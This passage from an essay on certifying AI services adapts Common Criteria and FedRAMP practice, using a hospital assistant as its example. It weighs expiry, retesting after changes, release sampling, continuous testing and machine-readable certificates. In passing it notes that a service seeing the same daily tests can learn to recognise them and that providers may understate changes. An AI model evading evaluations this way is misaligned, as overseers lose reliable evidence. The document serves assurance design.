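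Expiry is useful even if the service never changes, because attackers improve. Murdoch and colleagues recommend recertifying payment terminals whenever criminals gain new abilities, because certificates often stay valid for longer than the products are on the market. Expiry matters most for robustness grades, since a new automated attack can suddenly invalidate them.

But a fixed expiry date is arbitrary. A class valid for six months could be wrong after a week, and the provider must pay for new tests after six months even if nothing relevant has happened. Short periods also favour large providers that can afford constant testing.

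Buyers also need to know why a certificate ended. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, and only two of the products had a known vulnerability. The public record doesn't explain the rest. An AI scheme should state whether a class ended on schedule, because the provider stopped paying, or because someone broke the service.

### New tests after listed changes

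A scheme can also list the changes that require new tests. The list below is an illustration for the hospital assistant.

| Change | Properties to test again |
|---|---|
| New model weights or a different fallback model | All four |
| A new filter or other defence | All four, since a defence can weaken another property |
| New standing instructions | Robustness and confidentiality |
| A new tool, such as one that sends email | Robustness, confidentiality and auditability |
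| A new hosting company or type of server | Output integrity, confidentiality and auditability |

This ties the cost to actual changes, but it relies on someone to report and classify them accurately. In 2025, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, introduced rules that let providers classify their own significant changes and notify agencies instead of seeking approval each time. This lets providers improve their services faster, but they also have a reason to describe a big change as a small one.

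Common Criteria vendors can make minor changes without a full new evaluation, through maintenance updates. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Several others dismissed a flaw as outside the evaluated part of the product and gave the reasons only in a confidential report. A scheme for AI services should publish such reasons, and an outsider should compare the provider's list of changes with the hashes in the provider's logs.

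A list also misses slow drift. A provider could reword an assistant's standing instructions slightly every week, and after a year it might behave quite differently even though no single change looked important. The scheme could count small changes and require new tests after a set number of them.

### Certifying the release process

If a service changes too often to test each version, evaluators can examine how the provider tests and approves new versions. The EUCC already does this for some patches. A certificate can cover the vendor's patching procedure, which lets the vendor release an urgent fix for a critical flaw while the laboratory is still re-evaluating the product. Operators then no longer have to choose between a certified product and a patched one. However, Patel points out that newer mechanisms of this kind still start from a named version.

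The provider gains speed, and the buyer gives up direct evidence about the version in use. Anderson and Fuloria criticise the Common Criteria for letting vendors prove that they followed a method instead of proving that the product is secure. The corpus study partly answers their criticism, because configuration management, a matter of process, correlated most strongly with milder vulnerabilities.

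Evaluators can recover some direct evidence by testing a random sample of releases. If a provider makes 50 releases a year and evaluators test 5, they have a 10% chance of picking a particular faulty release. If 10 of the 50 have the fault, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 69%. Sampling can therefore detect persistent carelessness but will usually miss a single bad release.

Patel also raises the possibility of certifying a small, stable core while the rest of the product changes. In the hospital assistant, the core could be the code that stops any message from leaving without a doctor's approval. A grade 4 for that claim could remain valid after a model change, provided the code and its connections stayed the same. It would not cover the content of the new model's summaries.

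### Continuous testing

Automated tests can run on the live service every day, so they catch bad changes sooner. In 2025, FedRAMP started 20x, a pilot programme that replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks. The highest assurance level for company-wide AI audits, AAL-4, also relies on continuous checks.

Daily tests have to be inexpensive, which limits their depth. If a change raises the success rate of attacks from zero to 1%, and the scheme runs 20 independent attacks a day, the chance of noticing is about 18% on the first day (1 − 0.99^20) and about 76% within a week. Automated attackers also miss weaknesses that people find, so a service could pass every daily test and still fail against a skilled team.

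A provider that sees the same tests every day can learn to recognise them. Testers would have to keep changing their attacks and disguise them as ordinary use, which would make results from different months harder to compare. Frequent results would also require a rule for when to change a class. If one successful attack lowers the class immediately, a hospital might have to suspend its assistant and restore it two days later. A warning period would avoid this, but a weakened service would keep its class for a few days.

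### Machine-readable certificates

Common Criteria reports are free text in PDF files. Janovsky and colleagues needed 472 search patterns to extract facts such as certificate numbers and encryption methods, and they still couldn't find the certificate number for 77 certificates.

In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how certain Infineon chips generated encryption keys. An Austrian memo had warned EU governments in June and named two affected products. Estonia's national identity cards used a different certified chip that the memo didn't name, but it contained the same faulty software library. The Estonian government found out only in September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards. Tracing the connection through the certificates takes an expert who knows to search for the library. Once the certificates were in a database, Janovsky and colleagues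 could link 16 of them to the flaw and find 119 more that referred to those 16.

AI services share components in the same way, since many vendors rent the same few models. A machine-readable class could list the model, its fallback, the filters, the four grades, the attackers' budget and the expiry date. When researchers break one model, every hospital whose assistant depends on it could get a warning the same day. A hospital's software could also compare the listed hashes with the service's attestation whenever it connects. Patel recommends a similar check for network devices, a command that reports whether the device is still in its certified configuration.

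A fixed format leaves little room for explanation, and a provider can fill in every field correctly while leaving the riskiest part of its service outside the evaluation. The format may also reveal to attackers which services share a weakness. Patel doubts that purchasing departments would read the extra information, which is a good reason to have software check it.

### What carries over

An AI service needs a precisely defined target even more than conventional software does. The IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, had the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware. Researchers extracted the keys anyway by exploiting the software that ran on it, which the evaluation hadn't covered. An AI vendor could make the same mistake by certifying the protected hardware and leaving out the agent that runs inside it. The target should also include the customer's setup.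 Murdoch and colleagues note that a 1970 US government report recommended that inspectors check each installation as well as the design, a step that later schemes dropped. For a hospital, this would mean checking which records and tools its staff have connected to the assistant.

The separation of features from assurance also carries over, and it allows an AI scheme to combine the American and European approaches. The scheme could require exact conformance for the claims, so that every hospital assistant has to meet the same list of claims, and still grade the evidence for each one. Buyers could then compare products and see how thoroughly each was tested.

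Evaluators should continue to state which attacker a product can resist. Because card terminals had a $25,000 threshold, the paperclip attack proved that they had failed to meet it. A vague promise of "strong tamper resistance" would not have allowed such proof. The statement also has to include a date, because new attacks can invalidate it. Evaluators had tested the chips affected by ROCA against attackers of high potential, but new mathematics still defeated the chips.

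Accredited evaluators are worth keeping too, with stricter rules about who appoints them. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers shouldn't be free to choose their laboratory when others must rely on the certificate. For a hospital assistant, the authority could assign testers from a list of accredited teams, charge the vendor a standard fee and publish the report whether or not the service passes.
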